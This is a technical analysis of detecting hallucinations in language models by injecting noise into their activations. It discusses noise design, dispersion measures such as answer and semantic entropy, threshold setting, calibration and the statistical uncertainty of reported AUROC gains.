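The Bayesian derivation gives no reason to prefer the shared vector. Its surrogate distribution q(ω) is a product over the disturbed biases, which makes them independent, so sampling from it would mean drawing separate noise for each layer. The resulting model would be just as consistent, as long as each layer kept its own vector for the whole answer. Using the same vector in every chosen layer samples from a much narrower family of models.

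A likelier reason for its advantage is that shared noise adds up. Suppose that L layers receive noise and that, as a rough approximation, the skip connections carry it upwards unchanged. The total noise in one entry of the state then has

$$\text{mean } \frac{L\alpha}{2}, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \frac{L\alpha}{\sqrt{12}} \text{ (shared)} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\sqrt{L}\,\alpha}{\sqrt{12}} \text{ (separate)}.$$

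With eight layers and α = 0.05, the noise summed over the layers has a mean of 0.20 for both shared and separate vectors. The standard deviation is 0.115 for shared noise but only 0.041 for separate noise, because high draws in some layers partly cancel low draws in others. Only the variation around the mean makes the K answers differ, so separate vectors shift the answers by the same amount on average as a shared vector but make them vary less.

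Raising α doesn't fully solve this. To match the spread of shared noise over eight layers, separate noise needs an α √8 ≈ 2.8 times as large, which increases the common shift by the same factor. Zero-mean noise has no such shift. Comparing shared and separate zero-mean noise, with α tuned for each, would show whether sharing has any benefit besides making the noise stronger.

### Which layers and which blocks

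Liu and colleagues also tried adding noise to the lower, middle or upper layers, and to all layers at once, and found that the lower layers tolerate less noise. Noise added early passes through more attention and MLP blocks, each of which can amplify it or respond to it in an unusual way. The state also tends to be smaller in lower layers, where fewer blocks have added to it. Because Llama models rescale the state before each block, the effect of the noise depends on its size relative to the state. If the typical entry of the state is 0.1 in a lower layer and 1 in an upper one, noise of 0.03 is a 30% disturbance in the lower layer and 3% in the upper one.

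Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, provide some indirect support. They showed language models two sentences, disturbed the activations of one, and asked which had been disturbed. The models did slightly better when only the first third of the layers was disturbed than when all of them were. Early noise evidently has clear effects in later layers, although recognising noise is different from being harmed by it.

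Injecting noise into all layers rather than a third of them also changes the total amount of noise. With a shared vector and the same α, a 40-layer model accumulates 40ε by the top if every layer receives noise, but only about 13ε if a third do. A poor result from injecting noise into all layers could therefore mean that the noise was too strong. Isolating the effect of position requires a separate α for each choice of layers.

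Liu and colleagues tested attention activations as an alternative to MLP activations and kept the MLP blocks for their main experiments. There is little reason to expect a large difference if the noise is added to the attention block's output, because both blocks add their output to the same state. Noise in a layer's attention output reaches the same blocks as noise in the previous layer's MLP output, except for the layer's own attention block. Noise inside the attention calculation could behave quite differently, because it could change which earlier tokens the model attends to.

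The tables for these two comparisons are labelled Llama-2-7B-chat, but the results probably come from the 13B version. Their AUROC without noise is 67.55, which matches the 13B model's CSQA value in the main table, where the 7B model has 70.59. This matters to anyone who copies the layer numbers, because the 13B model has 40 layers and the 7B model has 32.

The results also make it hard to rank the options. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues report 67.55 ± 1.02 without noise and 69.10 ± 0.94 with it for the larger model on CSQA. The gain is 1.55 points, so a half-point difference between two positions would be weak evidence that one is better.

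### Uniform, Gaussian and zero-mean noise

The main experiments use uniform noise, and Liu and colleagues also tried a bounded Gaussian, which excludes values beyond a fixed limit. The shape should matter little when the mean and variance are the same, because the next matrix computes weighted sums of thousands of disturbed entries, and such sums are close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual terms. The shape would matter more if a few entries had a dominant effect, because an unbounded distribution could occasionally disturb one of them very strongly.

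Positive noise causes a common shift in the activations, so the effect of its mean needs a separate test. Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 70.72 without noise, 72.27 with zero-mean noise and 72.83 with positive noise. Zero-mean noise gave almost three quarters of the gain, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the common shift. The remaining difference of 0.56 points is about the size of the error margins in the slides for GSM8K and CSQA (0.3 to 1.0). These figures don't support the argument that noise should be positive to resemble SiLU activations, but they also give no reason to avoid positive noise.

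The choice between positive and zero-mean noise has no effect in some networks. Positive noise U(0, α) equals zero-mean noise U(−α/2, α/2) plus α/2 in every entry. LayerNorm, the normalisation used in GPT-2 and other older models, subtracts the average of the entries before rescaling them, which removes any constant added to all of them. If the network applies LayerNorm every time it uses the state, as GPT-2 does, the two kinds of noise produce identical models. Llama models use RMSNorm, which rescales without subtracting the average, so the shift remains.

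### Why not dropout?

When Liu and colleagues applied dropout at a rate of only 1%, accuracy fell from 70.11 to 67.50. They attribute the decline to Llama models being trained without dropout.

This can't be the full explanation, because these models weren't trained with additive noise either, yet they tolerate it. The two disturbances affect large activations differently. Uniform noise changes each entry by at most α, whereas 1% dropout removes about 41 of 4,096 entries each time and is as likely to remove an entry of 50 as one of 0.05. Yang and Zhang cite evidence that models without explicit biases may use a few outlier activations instead. If Llama models, which lack MLP biases, rely on such outliers, deleting them even rarely could do considerable damage.

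Fornasiere and colleagues found much greater tolerance on an easier task. They zeroed entries in the attention and MLP outputs of every layer while the model read one short sentence, and rescaled the remaining entries to keep the average unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B still answered at least 95% of simple comprehension questions correctly at a dropout rate of 46%. But the dropout covered only that sentence, and the answer was a single token. When a model writes a long solution under dropout, it can make an error at any token, and later steps can build on that error.

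### Choosing the noise magnitude

Liu and colleagues search a grid from 0.01 to 0.11 for α, and the selected values differ between models and benchmarks. Stronger noise produces more disagreement, which helps to expose uncertain answers. Too much noise also makes the model fail on questions it could otherwise answer, so the search has to balance detection against accuracy.

AUROC alone is a poor guide to this balance. In the GSM8K case study, whether a question counts as a hallucination depends on the disturbed models' most frequent answer, so changing α can change which questions count as errors. Suppose strong noise causes some easy questions to get ten scattered wrong answers each. The detector will find these new errors easily, and its AUROC may rise even though the system as a whole has become worse. Accuracy at the chosen α should therefore be compared with accuracy at α = 0.

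The search also needs questions with known answers, which should be separate from those used for the final evaluation. If six settings are equally good and each measured AUROC has an independent error of about 0.5 points, the best of the six will look about 0.6 points better than it is. The real effect should be smaller because neighbouring values of α give related results, but several of the comparisons above show differences of this size.

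Fornasiere and colleagues made measurements that indicate how much the right scale depends on the model. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the attention and MLP outputs of every layer for one sentence. For each of eight models, they recorded the largest σ that had no effect on the model's ability to tell which sentence was disturbed. They also recorded the largest σ, and the largest dropout rate, at which the model still answered at least 95% of easy comprehension questions correctly.

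| Model | Largest σ without visible effect | Largest tolerated σ | Largest tolerated dropout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.46 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

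The amount of noise tolerated varies by a factor of almost 70 across the eight models. Within each model, the level that is too much is only about two to four times the level that has no visible effect. Noise from U(0, α) has a root mean square of α/√3, so Liu and colleagues' grid corresponds to roughly 0.006 to 0.064. That whole range is above what Mistral-Small tolerated and below the level at which noise began to affect Seed-OSS or Qwen3-32B. The thresholds don't transfer exactly to Liu and colleagues' setup, because Fornasiere and colleagues added noise to both kinds of block in every layer and did not share one vector among layers and tokens. Still, a grid this narrow is unlikely to suit all eight models.

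Dropout at rate p, with the remaining entries rescaled, causes a disturbance whose root mean square is √(p/(1−p)) times that of the activations. The tolerated rates in the dropout column correspond to disturbances between 0.9 and 2.5 times the size of the activations, less than a threefold range. Much of the variation in the noise columns therefore seems to come from differences in activation size between models, and noise set as a fraction of activation size should transfer much better between them.

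Liu and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, which scales the noise for each model to the size of its activations. On GSM8K, the rule gave an AUROC of 79.94, compared with 82.70 for the tuned α and 76.53 without noise, so it kept about 55% of the gain from tuned noise. Activation size can be measured on unlabelled text, so the rule can be applied without an answer key. The rule also removes the conflict between per-benchmark tuning and the Bayesian reading.

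Activations differ in size between layers as well as between models, so a single scale per model can be too strong for the lower layers and too weak for the upper ones. It might be better to set the noise in each layer to a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's activations. The layers could still share one random vector, multiplied by a different factor in each.

### How a bad setting shows itself

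If α is too small, the noise changes almost nothing. Under greedy decoding, the ten answers to each question are identical, so every question has an answer entropy of zero and the AUROC is 50%. With temperature sampling, the AUROC is instead the same as without noise. If α is far too large, the ten answers to each question all differ, so every question has an entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats and the AUROC is again 50%. A useful α is between these extremes, where the noise changes the answers to some questions but not others.

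A researcher can detect either extreme without an answer key by running the method on a few hundred ordinary questions and counting how many get ten identical answers and how many get ten different ones. If nearly all the questions fall into the same group, α needs to change. The counts should be compared with those from the same model without noise, since some question sets are so easy or so hard that agreement or disagreement is normal.

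Another warning sign is invalid answers, meaning outputs from which the scoring program can't extract a final answer, for example because the model repeats a phrase until it reaches the length limit or never states a result. They can also mislead the detector. If the program gives every invalid output the same label, ten broken answers look like perfect agreement, and the detector treats the question as reliable. If the program discards them, the entropy may be calculated from two or three answers instead of ten. It is safer to report the share of invalid answers for each α and to reject settings where that share is clearly higher than it is without noise.

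Falling accuracy can reveal damage that these checks miss, because a disturbed model may write fluent solutions with valid but wrong answers. Measuring accuracy requires labelled questions, though a small set is enough to notice a large drop. A drop of two or three points, like the one Liu and colleagues saw with dropout, is harder to confirm, because at 70% accuracy a test with 500 questions has a standard error of about two points. Testing both settings on the same questions helps, since one can then count how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

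## Scoring the samples and deciding what to flag

Detection by noise injection also requires choosing a dispersion measure and a threshold, and both choices matter a good deal. In one comparison on TriviaQA, the gap between the best and worst measures was twice the largest gain from adding noise.

### Six ways to measure disagreement

Liu and colleagues mostly use answer entropy, which ignores the reasoning and looks only at how the K samples divide among distinct final answers.

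For GSM8K and CSQA, the prompt contains worked examples that finish with "The answer is", so a program can extract whatever follows and look for exact matches. TriviaQA answers vary in wording, so the program groups those with similar BERT embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

One GSM8K question asks how many bolts of fiber a robe takes in total if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half as much white. Suppose three samples answer 3, 3 and 4. The entropy of these answers is −(2/3) ln(2/3) − (1/3) ln(1/3) = 0.637 nats. Liu and colleagues print 0.275 for this example because they used base-10 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every score by the same constant, so it doesn't affect AUROC, but it can change which questions a fixed threshold flags. A threshold of 0.5 would flag this question in nats but accept it in base 10.

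Answer entropy works only if each reply has a final answer that a program can find. It is also coarse. Ten samples can divide among distinct answers in only 42 ways, so many questions get the same score.

Semantic entropy extends the idea to free text by grouping answers according to meaning. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a separate classifier that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers go in the same cluster if each entails the other. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the example of "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" as replies to a question about the capital of France. The score is the entropy of the clusters, each weighted either by the probability that the language model gave the answers in it or by its share of the samples.

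The classifier's mistakes affect the score, so a correct answer worded in two ways can count as disagreement. The score also leaves out how much the answers within a cluster vary and how far apart the clusters are, because the clusters are all-or-nothing. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) point to this second weakness in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, and it grows as answers get longer.

Lexical similarity needs no classifier. It averages the word overlap over all pairs of answers:

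$$S = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{ROUGE-L}(y_i, y_j).$$

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and in its usual form divides twice that length by the total number of words in both. A low S means high uncertainty. The weakness of ROUGE-L is that it compares words rather than meaning. "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" give the same answer but score 0.4, because they share only one word and have five in total. The drug targets "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" contradict each other but score higher, at 0.5.

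SelfCheckGPT-NLI looks for contradictions directly. It takes one answer as the main one and compares each of its sentences with the K sampled answers. For each comparison, the NLI model produces a logit c_k for contradiction and a logit e_k for entailment. The score of a sentence is

$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{\exp(c_k)}{\exp(c_k)+\exp(e_k)}.$$

This formula leaves out the classifier's third option, that neither relation holds. If the logits are −2 for contradiction and −3 for entailment, the comparison contributes 0.73 even when the third option is far more probable than both.

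EigenScore works on the network's internal states instead of the text. It takes the state at the last token of each answer, usually from a middle layer, and computes the K × K covariance matrix of these states. If the matrix has eigenvalues λ_i, the score is

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \ln(\lambda_i + c),$$

where c is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite when the states coincide. Large eigenvalues mean that the states are spread out. The score depends on the layer, and noise injection makes that choice more delicate. If the noise enters from layer 20 upwards, a state taken from layer 16 changes only when the text changes. A state taken from layer 25 also contains the noise itself, so ten identical answers would no longer have identical states.

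The sixth measure, length-normalised predictive entropy, uses the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens. For answers of L_k tokens,

$$PE = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{1}{L_k}\sum_t \ln p(y^k_t \mid y^k_{<t}, x).$$

This score can be high even when all ten answers are identical, if the model gave each a low probability, so it doesn't strictly measure disagreement. Computing it requires access to the model's probabilities. *CausalGaze* (2026) notes that the main objection to such scores is that different sentences can have the same meaning, so a model can look uncertain about a fact when only the wording is uncertain. Dividing by length causes the opposite problem in long answers, where it can hide uncertainty about a fact. If the only uncertain token in a 20-token sentence is an even choice between two names, that choice adds just 0.035 to the score.

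### The measure can matter more than the noise

Liu and colleagues compared five of these measures on TriviaQA, with ten samples per question, a temperature of 0.5 and noise drawn from U(0, 0.09). The table gives the AUROC for each measure.

| Measure | Without noise | With noise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 79.28 | 79.92 | 0.64 |
| EigenScore | 77.67 | 78.19 | 0.52 |
| Lexical similarity | 77.40 | 78.90 | 1.50 |
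| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 75.80 | 77.53 | 1.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 75.70 | 77.21 | 1.51 |

Noise improved every measure, which suggests that the gain does not depend on one way of scoring. But predictive entropy without noise beat every other measure even when noise was added to them. Someone using semantic entropy could gain 1.51 points by adding noise, or 3.58 by switching to predictive entropy instead. Answer entropy, which Liu and colleagues used in most of their experiments, reached only 75.05 on TriviaQA with the same noise range.

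Predictive entropy probably does well here because it can rank questions on which all ten answers agree. Answer entropy scores all of these questions zero, while predictive entropy distinguishes an answer the model gave a probability of 0.99 from one it gave 0.6.

Its small gain from noise may also be due to how the answers are scored. If each noisy model scores only its own answer, the average measures each model's own uncertainty and leaves out most of the disagreement between models. To include that disagreement, one could compute each answer's probability under all K noisy models and average these probabilities before taking the logarithm. This takes K² scoring runs, but scoring a finished answer is much faster than writing one because the network can process all its tokens at once.

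Other comparisons rank the measures differently. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested three of them on three question-answering datasets, using ten samples at a temperature of 1. It varied two conditions. One was whether the prompt included five example answers. The other was how to decide which answers were wrong, either by low ROUGE overlap with the reference answer or by asking another language model to judge. These are the average AUROC values for Llama-3.1-8B:

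| Measure | No examples, ROUGE labels | No examples, judge's labels | Five examples, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 54.7 | 61.7 | 75.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 75.1 | 76.0 | 77.3 |
| EigenScore | 76.3 | 68.6 | 74.7 |

Whether EigenScore or semantic entropy ranks first depends only on which labels are used. The judge's labels are more credible, because they agreed with human labels far better in a check of 200 answers (0.72 against 0.14 on the study's agreement score). Adding examples to the prompt improved detection with predictive entropy by 14 points, presumably because the answers became short and uniform in style. Liu and colleagues put ten examples in their TriviaQA prompt, which favours predictive entropy, so its lead may not hold for a chatbot that answers in full sentences.

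The same study found that the mean and spread of answer length often detected errors as well as semantic entropy did. Length would be a useful baseline for noise injection, since noise could make uncertain answers longer or more variable in length, and a score might partly reflect that.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only the text of the answers. With five samples per question, semantic entropy averaged 76.1 over three datasets and four models, and SelfCheckGPT-NLI averaged 78.3. Liu and colleagues found almost no difference between the two without noise. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, a method that doesn't measure dispersion scored higher than both, at 82.5. It asks the model to list several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to one, then averages the stated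 probabilities over repeated samples.

The measures can be combined. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 uncertainty scores and found that combining several improved detection notably, even with simple averaging. Answer entropy from noisy samples and predictive entropy from the unmodified model would be natural candidates, because the first reflects disagreement between the noisy models and the second can distinguish between questions on which they agree.

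### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

Entropy computed from the pooled answers measures total uncertainty, so it doesn't separate variation between the noisy models from variation within each model's own answers. The standard procedure can't separate them because it draws only one answer per noise vector, and measuring the variation within a model requires several.

The remedy is to draw several noise vectors and sample several answers with each, which is called nested sampling. The epistemic part of the uncertainty is the entropy of the pooled answers minus the average entropy of the answers from each vector.

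Suppose the first noise vector gives answer A four times and answer B once, and the second gives A once and B four times. The ten pooled answers contain five of each, so their entropy is 0.693 nats. Within each vector the split is 4 to 1, which has an entropy of 0.500 nats. The difference, 0.193 nats, is the estimated epistemic part of the uncertainty.

Small samples make this estimate unreliable. They tend to miss rare answers and exaggerate common ones, so entropy computed from observed frequencies is too low on average. *Complexity in animal communication* (2013) gives the approximate shortfall as (m − 1)/(2n) for m possible answers and n samples. With two possible answers, that is 0.10 nats for a group of five and 0.05 for the pool of ten. The group entropy is underestimated by more, so subtracting it from the pool entropy makes the epistemic part look too large.

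If the noise had no effect and every answer were A or B with equal probability, an exact calculation shows that two groups of five would still give an average difference of 0.063 nats, and a difference of 0.193 or more about 11% of the time. Adding more noise vectors makes the error worse, because the entropy estimated within each group of five stays too low while the pooled estimate becomes accurate. With ten groups of five, the average false difference rises to about 0.1. The error is also largest for questions with many plausible answers, so the score still includes some of the aleatoric uncertainty it was meant to exclude.

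Bias corrections exist, but *SENECA* (2026) points out that no estimator of discrete entropy is unbiased in general, and reducing the bias may increase the variance. Larger groups are safer but require more computation. Ten vectors with ten answers each would take 100 answers per question instead of the usual ten.

Scoring takes less compute when the model answers a multiple-choice question immediately with a letter. A single run with one noise vector gives the probability of every letter, so the entropy of the answer under that noise can be calculated without sampling. This doesn't work when the model reasons first, because the letter then depends on the reasoning it samples.

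The epistemic part may be no better than the total at detecting hallucinations, because it is zero when every noisy model is equally unsure, and such questions often get wrong answers. *Beyond Output Confidence* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines ordinary output uncertainty with a measure of how stable an answer is over several randomised runs of the network. It reports that the combination consistently beat strong baselines that used uncertainty alone. This favours using nested sampling to get a second score alongside the total.

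### How many answers to draw

With one sample, answer entropy is always zero, so the AUROC is 50% with or without noise. Liu and colleagues varied the number of samples, K, from 1 to 20 on GSM8K, using Llama-2-7B-chat at a temperature of 0.5. They generated 40 answers per question and repeatedly drew K of them to estimate error margins for each result. Detection improved as K grew, and noise improved it further across sample sizes without lowering accuracy. The accuracy of the most frequent answer also rose with K, so the set of questions counted as errors changed slightly as K increased.

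Extra samples mainly help by revealing less common answers. If the second most likely answer has a probability of 0.1, it appears at least once in 41% of runs with five samples, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. Each doubling requires twice as many extra samples as the one before, and eventually raises this chance by less. Wang and Zhang found that the AUROC of sampling methods generally increases with the number of samples.

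Ten samples are few when a question has many possible answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If k distinct answers appear in n samples and f₁ of them appear exactly once, the estimated total is

$$\frac{kn}{n-f_1}.$$

Suppose that six samples answer A and the other four answer B, C, D and E. The samples contain five distinct answers, and the formula estimates about 8.3 in total, including unseen ones. The formula breaks down when all the answers differ, because n − f₁ is then zero, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with a second estimator based on graded similarity scores from an NLI model.

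They ranked ten measures on five models and four datasets. Three measures could plausibly rank first, and two of those estimate the number of distinct meanings, one with this combined method and the other with NLI alone. Both ranked above semantic entropy, so a plain count of meanings evidently contains most of the information that the more elaborate scores use.

### Setting a threshold

The usual way to set a threshold is to run the detector on questions with known answers and choose the value that reaches a target, such as flagging 80% of the wrong answers.

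Bakman and colleagues measured how well such thresholds carry over to new questions. They set thresholds on 500 questions, applied them to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, and recorded the gap between the target and actual share of wrong answers flagged. The table shows the average gap over all targets, in percentage points, for Llama-3-8B without noise.

| Measure | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Set on Natural Questions | Set on GSM8K |
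|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 3.2 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| EigenScore | 4.0 | 9.6 | 29.5 |

All three measures work well when the threshold is set on the same kind of question as the one being scored. Semantic entropy remains usable with a threshold from a different kind of question, but EigenScore becomes unreliable when the threshold comes from mathematics problems, because its scale depends on internal states that can differ between tasks for reasons unrelated to error. Thresholds can sometimes transfer tolerably, as *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) found between two benchmarks of long factual texts. However, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that simpler classifiers became "over-confidently wrong" as the test data moved further from the data used to set them up.

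Stronger noise raises the entropy of most questions, so a threshold chosen at one noise level α will flag too many or too few questions at another. When α is tuned per benchmark, the same entropy may indicate a different risk of hallucination for trivia than for arithmetic. The threshold should be set again after any change to the noise, the temperature, the number of samples or the model.

The choice of threshold is also limited because answer entropy can take only certain values. With ten samples, the lowest score above zero is 0.325 nats, for a 9 to 1 split. A threshold above zero but no higher than 0.325 flags every question with any disagreement. A threshold of zero flags every question, so no useful threshold can catch an error that all ten samples repeat. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) suggests breaking ties by adding small random numbers to the tied scores. An exact share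 of the questions can then be flagged, but the choice among tied questions is random. Breaking ties by predictive entropy would make that choice informative.

It also matters which answer the system shows the user. In their case study, Liu and colleagues judge the most frequent answer among the noisy samples. McCabe and colleagues, like Wang and Zhang, generate a separate answer at a temperature of 0.1 and use the varied samples only to score it. With noise injection, the unmodified model could similarly write the answer, and the noisy copies would be used only to estimate uncertainty. The noise then couldn't damage the answer or change which questions count as errors, so AUROC values with and without noise would be more directly comparable.

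### Ranking, calibration and abstention

A detector can rank questions perfectly even if its scores aren't probabilities of error. For example, an entropy of 0.5 nats doesn't mean a 50% chance of being wrong. A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that answers given a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

A method can be worse than others at ranking answers but better calibrated. In Wang and Zhang's comparison of eleven sampling methods, the one with the lowest average AUROC, 75.6, had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy, at 12.0 points. Many of these methods don't produce probabilities, so Wang and Zhang had to convert their scores first, and the calibration figures partly reflect that conversion. Answer entropy can also be converted, given enough labelled questions, by recording the error rate at each level of entropy and reporting that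 rate instead.

Calibration matters when unnoticed errors and checks are not equally bad. If an unnoticed error is ten times as bad as having a person check an answer, checking is worthwhile whenever the probability of error exceeds 10%. Applying this rule requires knowing which entropy value corresponds to a 10% probability of error.

The fraction of flagged answers that are wrong also depends on how often the language model makes errors. Suppose a detector flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 250, and 72% of those are wrong. The answers it doesn't flag are 84% accurate, compared with 70% for the full set. If only 50 of the 1,000 are wrong, it flags 125, and 24% of those are wrong. The same detector can therefore seem worse to the people who review its flags when the language model is more accurate.

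Liu and colleagues tested abstention, where the system declines to answer the questions with the highest uncertainty. They ran Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and measured accuracy on the answered questions at coverage levels from 10% to 100%, where coverage is the share of questions the system answers. With noise, accuracy was higher at low coverage, and errors fell more steeply as the system declined more questions.

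They present this as evidence of better calibration, but doubling every entropy would leave the curve unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the scores and on which answers are right. The experiment does support better ranking among the questions with the lowest entropy, which AUROC averages together with all the others. At low coverage, most of the accepted questions probably have ten identical answers. Higher accuracy there suggests that noise varied the answers to some questions for which ordinary sampling gave the same wrong answer ten times. Without the noise, those are the errors a user would have most reason to trust.

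## Measured gains across datasets and models

Liu and colleagues tested noise injection on six models with 2 to 13 billion weights. They used 1,319 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, 1,221 multiple-choice questions from CSQA and about 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Noise raised the AUROC by an average of about 4.6 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on CSQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA.

### The main experiment

For each question, Liu and colleagues generated 40 answers at a temperature of 0.5, both with and without noise. They drew ten of the 40, computed the answer entropy, and checked the most frequent answer against the answer key. They repeated the draw 25 times to get an average AUROC and an error margin. This takes about a million answers per model, before any tuning of the noise magnitude α, which may be one reason all the models are small.

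The conference slides by Liu and colleagues give results for five of the models. Each cell of the table shows the AUROC without noise, the AUROC with noise and the difference.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 51.36 → 57.11 (+5.75) | 58.97 → 61.71 (+2.74) | 68.65 → 69.38 (+0.73) |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 65.86 → 72.51 (+6.65) | 75.05 → 76.60 (+1.55) | 82.00 → 82.02 (+0.02) |
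| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.06 → 81.26 (+3.20) | 72.96 → 75.01 (+2.05) | 77.59 → 79.42 (+1.83) |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 71.56 → 76.14 (+4.58) | 70.59 → 71.56 (+0.97) | 74.03 → 75.05 (+1.02) |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 77.20 → 79.25 (+2.05) | 67.55 → 69.10 (+1.55) | 73.39 → 75.10 (+1.71) |

The published paper has different figures for Mistral and adds a sixth model, Llama-3.2-3B, whose AUROC on GSM8K rose from 76.53 to 82.70. The averages given earlier use the published figures for all six models.

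The detector makes a ranking error when it puts a pair of wrong and right answers in the wrong order. For Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, noise reduced the share of pairs ranked wrongly from 28.4% to 23.9%, removing about one in six errors. On TriviaQA, the same model's share fell from 26.0% to 25.0%, removing about one error in 25. Gemma's GSM8K score is close to chance without noise and rises to 57.11 with it, which is still too low for a useful detector.

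### Why arithmetic gains most

The gains depend more on the dataset than on the model. The smallest gain on GSM8K, 2.05 points, is larger than every gain on TriviaQA, and Phi-3 has both the largest and the smallest gains in the table.

How well ordinary sampling does on a dataset does not fully explain how much noise helps. Llama-2-7B started at similar levels on all three datasets, between 70.59 and 74.03, but gained more than four times as much on GSM8K as on either of the others. Limited room to improve may still account for Phi-3's tiny gain on TriviaQA, where it started at 82.00.

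The length of the answers is a more likely explanation. Suppose a trivia question has two possible one-token answers, and the first has a logit that is higher by 2. At T = 0.5, the model picks the second answer 1.8% of the time. If noise changes the gap to 2.5 in half of the copies and 1.5 in the other half, the average rises only to 2.7%. But if a written solution contains 20 choices like this one, noise raises the chance of departing from the usual path at least once, and so perhaps reaching a different final number, from 30% to 37%.

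CSQA fits this explanation, because its prompts ask for some reasoning before the answer but common-sense questions need less of it than arithmetic does. But the three datasets also differ in subject and answer format, so the table can't isolate the effect of length. Asking the same GSM8K questions with and without written reasoning would be a better test. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty methods under both conditions, though not noise injection, and found that a method's effectiveness depends on the type of task and on whether the model reasons first.

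The choice of dispersion measure doesn't seem to explain the small gains on TriviaQA, because the gains were also small, between 0.52 and 1.73 points, with the five other measures that Liu and colleagues tried.

### Accuracy under noise

For Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, the most frequent answer was correct on 23.64% of questions without noise and 24.09% with it, or about 312 questions compared with 318.

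The slides present this as an improvement in accuracy, which is plausible because a vote among slightly different models can cancel some of their individual mistakes. But a difference of six questions is very little evidence. If noise changed the verdict on 60 questions, and each change was equally likely to help or hurt, the net change would typically be about eight questions in either direction. It is safer to conclude that this amount of noise did not visibly reduce accuracy.

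The model's low accuracy also affects how useful the detector is. The model gets 76% of the problems wrong, so flagging every answer would be right that often. A better ranking would still help find the minority of correct answers, but few people would choose this model for arithmetic.

### Adding noise to shuffled prompts

Changing the prompt can also make the answers vary. The prompts in these experiments contain several worked examples, whose order should have no bearing on the question that follows. Liu and colleagues tested noise combined with shuffling these examples.

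Ou and colleagues divide the sources of variation in a language model's answers into the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and the procedure that picks tokens. Shuffling the examples in the prompt varies the input while the weights stay fixed. It exposes answers that depend on an irrelevant detail of the prompt, which is close to what Farquhar and colleagues mean by a confabulation. Adding noise varies the parameters instead, and it can change an answer that stays the same however the examples are ordered.

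Shuffling the examples in a prompt still produces ordinary text, so the activations should stay within the model's usual range, whereas noise can push them outside it. Shuffling also doesn't require tuning a noise level, and it works with models available only through a company's interface. But it needs a prompt that contains several examples, and most questions put to a chatbot have none.

### How certain the gains are

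The slides report small error margins for the AUROC, of 0.3 to 0.8 points on GSM8K, 0.4 to 1.0 on CSQA and about 0.1 on TriviaQA. These margins come from redrawing ten answers out of 40 for the same questions, so they indicate how much the AUROC would change if the same model answered those questions again. They don't include the variation between different sets of similar questions, which is larger and which anyone using the method on new questions needs to know.

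The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a rough estimate of it. For an AUROC of A, with m wrong answers and n right ones, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}},$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

Q₁ estimates the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers both score higher than one right answer. Q₂ estimates the probability that one wrong answer scores higher than two right ones. For Llama-2-7B on GSM8K without noise, A is 0.7156, m is 1,007 and n is 312. This gives Q₁ = 0.557 and Q₂ = 0.597, and therefore

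$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.204 + 45.3 + 26.4}{314{,}184}} \approx 0.015.$$

The standard error is about 1.5 points, three times the margin of 0.51 in the slides. This figure is approximate because the formula assumes that scores vary smoothly, but answer entropy has many ties. Still, it is in line with the 95% intervals in *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a large comparison of hallucination detectors. Those intervals extended about 2.4 points on either side on average, using datasets of roughly 500 to 1,600 items.

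The same formula gives a standard error of about 1.4 points for the AUROC with noise. Both AUROC values come from the same questions, so the gain of 4.58 points should have a smaller standard error than the 2.0 points it would have if they came from separate sets. Much of the sampling error should be common to both values and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The amount that cancels depends on the correlation between the two errors, which Liu and colleagues do not report.

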